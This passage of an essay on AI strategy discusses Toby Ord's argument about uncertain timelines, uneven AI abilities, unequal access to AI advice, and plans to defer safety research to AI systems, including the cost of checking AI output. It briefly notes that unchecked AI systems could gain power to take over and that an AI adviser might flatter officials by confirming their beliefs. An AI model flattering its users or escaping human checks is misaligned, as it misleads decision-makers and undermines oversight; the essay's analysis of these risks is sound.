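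Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this should affect how people divide up their work. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord thinks AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself, but still finds one credible. Ord wants a range of work that would be useful whether AI matches people in general ability next year or after 2040. People will have to make far more decisions without AI help if it is 15 years away than if it is two years away.

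### Uneven abilities and unequal access

Another concern, raised by Ord, is that AI's engineering abilities could take off well before its conceptual and philosophical ones. New weapons or surveillance methods would then arrive before good advice about them. The 2026 tests give this worry some support, since models were better at designing studies than at choosing what to study.

Vaintrob and her co-authors respond by keeping conceptual questions among those to work on now. But this work is some of the slowest and hardest to judge, so a field that concentrated on it might have few results when the help arrived.

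Even excellent AI advice doesn't help people who can't get it. Ord mentioned that outside researchers might not have the tools that AI companies use internally. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the most powerful public models. Access can also disappear, as it did when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. These problems are easier to solve than most in AI strategy. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train their staff now, which would raise *q* for many questions at once.

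### Whether to trust the advice

Leading AI companies already plan to defer some of their safety work. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they will increasingly rely on AI systems to help make AI safe.

According to Cotra, people slow the work down if they check everything the AI systems produce, but may give the systems the power to take over if they stop checking. Developers therefore have to find a combination of safeguards that would justify relying on AI's results before they can use AI to do most of the research.

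The time people need to check AI analysis could limit how much deferral helps. Suppose a person can check a piece of analysis in a fifth of the time a person would take to write it. If people check everything, the same staff can produce at most five times as much as they could write themselves, however fast the AI works. To produce 100 times as much, they would have to check each piece in 1% of the time a person would take to write it, or accept most of it unchecked. They could have other AI systems do the checking, but then they would have to trust those systems.

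The problem is worse for strategy than for much of safety research, where an experiment can sometimes show that an idea fails. If an AI adviser flattered an official by confirming his beliefs, people might never find out. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope companies can reduce this danger by deciding early how advisers should behave, for example by having them present considerations the user would rather ignore.

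Doing some of the work now may also help people check AI systems' answers later. Strategists who have struggled with a question should be better at recognising a good answer, just as an employer who knows a job well is better at hiring someone to do it. They would also have examples for training and testing the AI system. Ord's formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the answers that present research provides. The practice could be worth having even if *q* were close to one.
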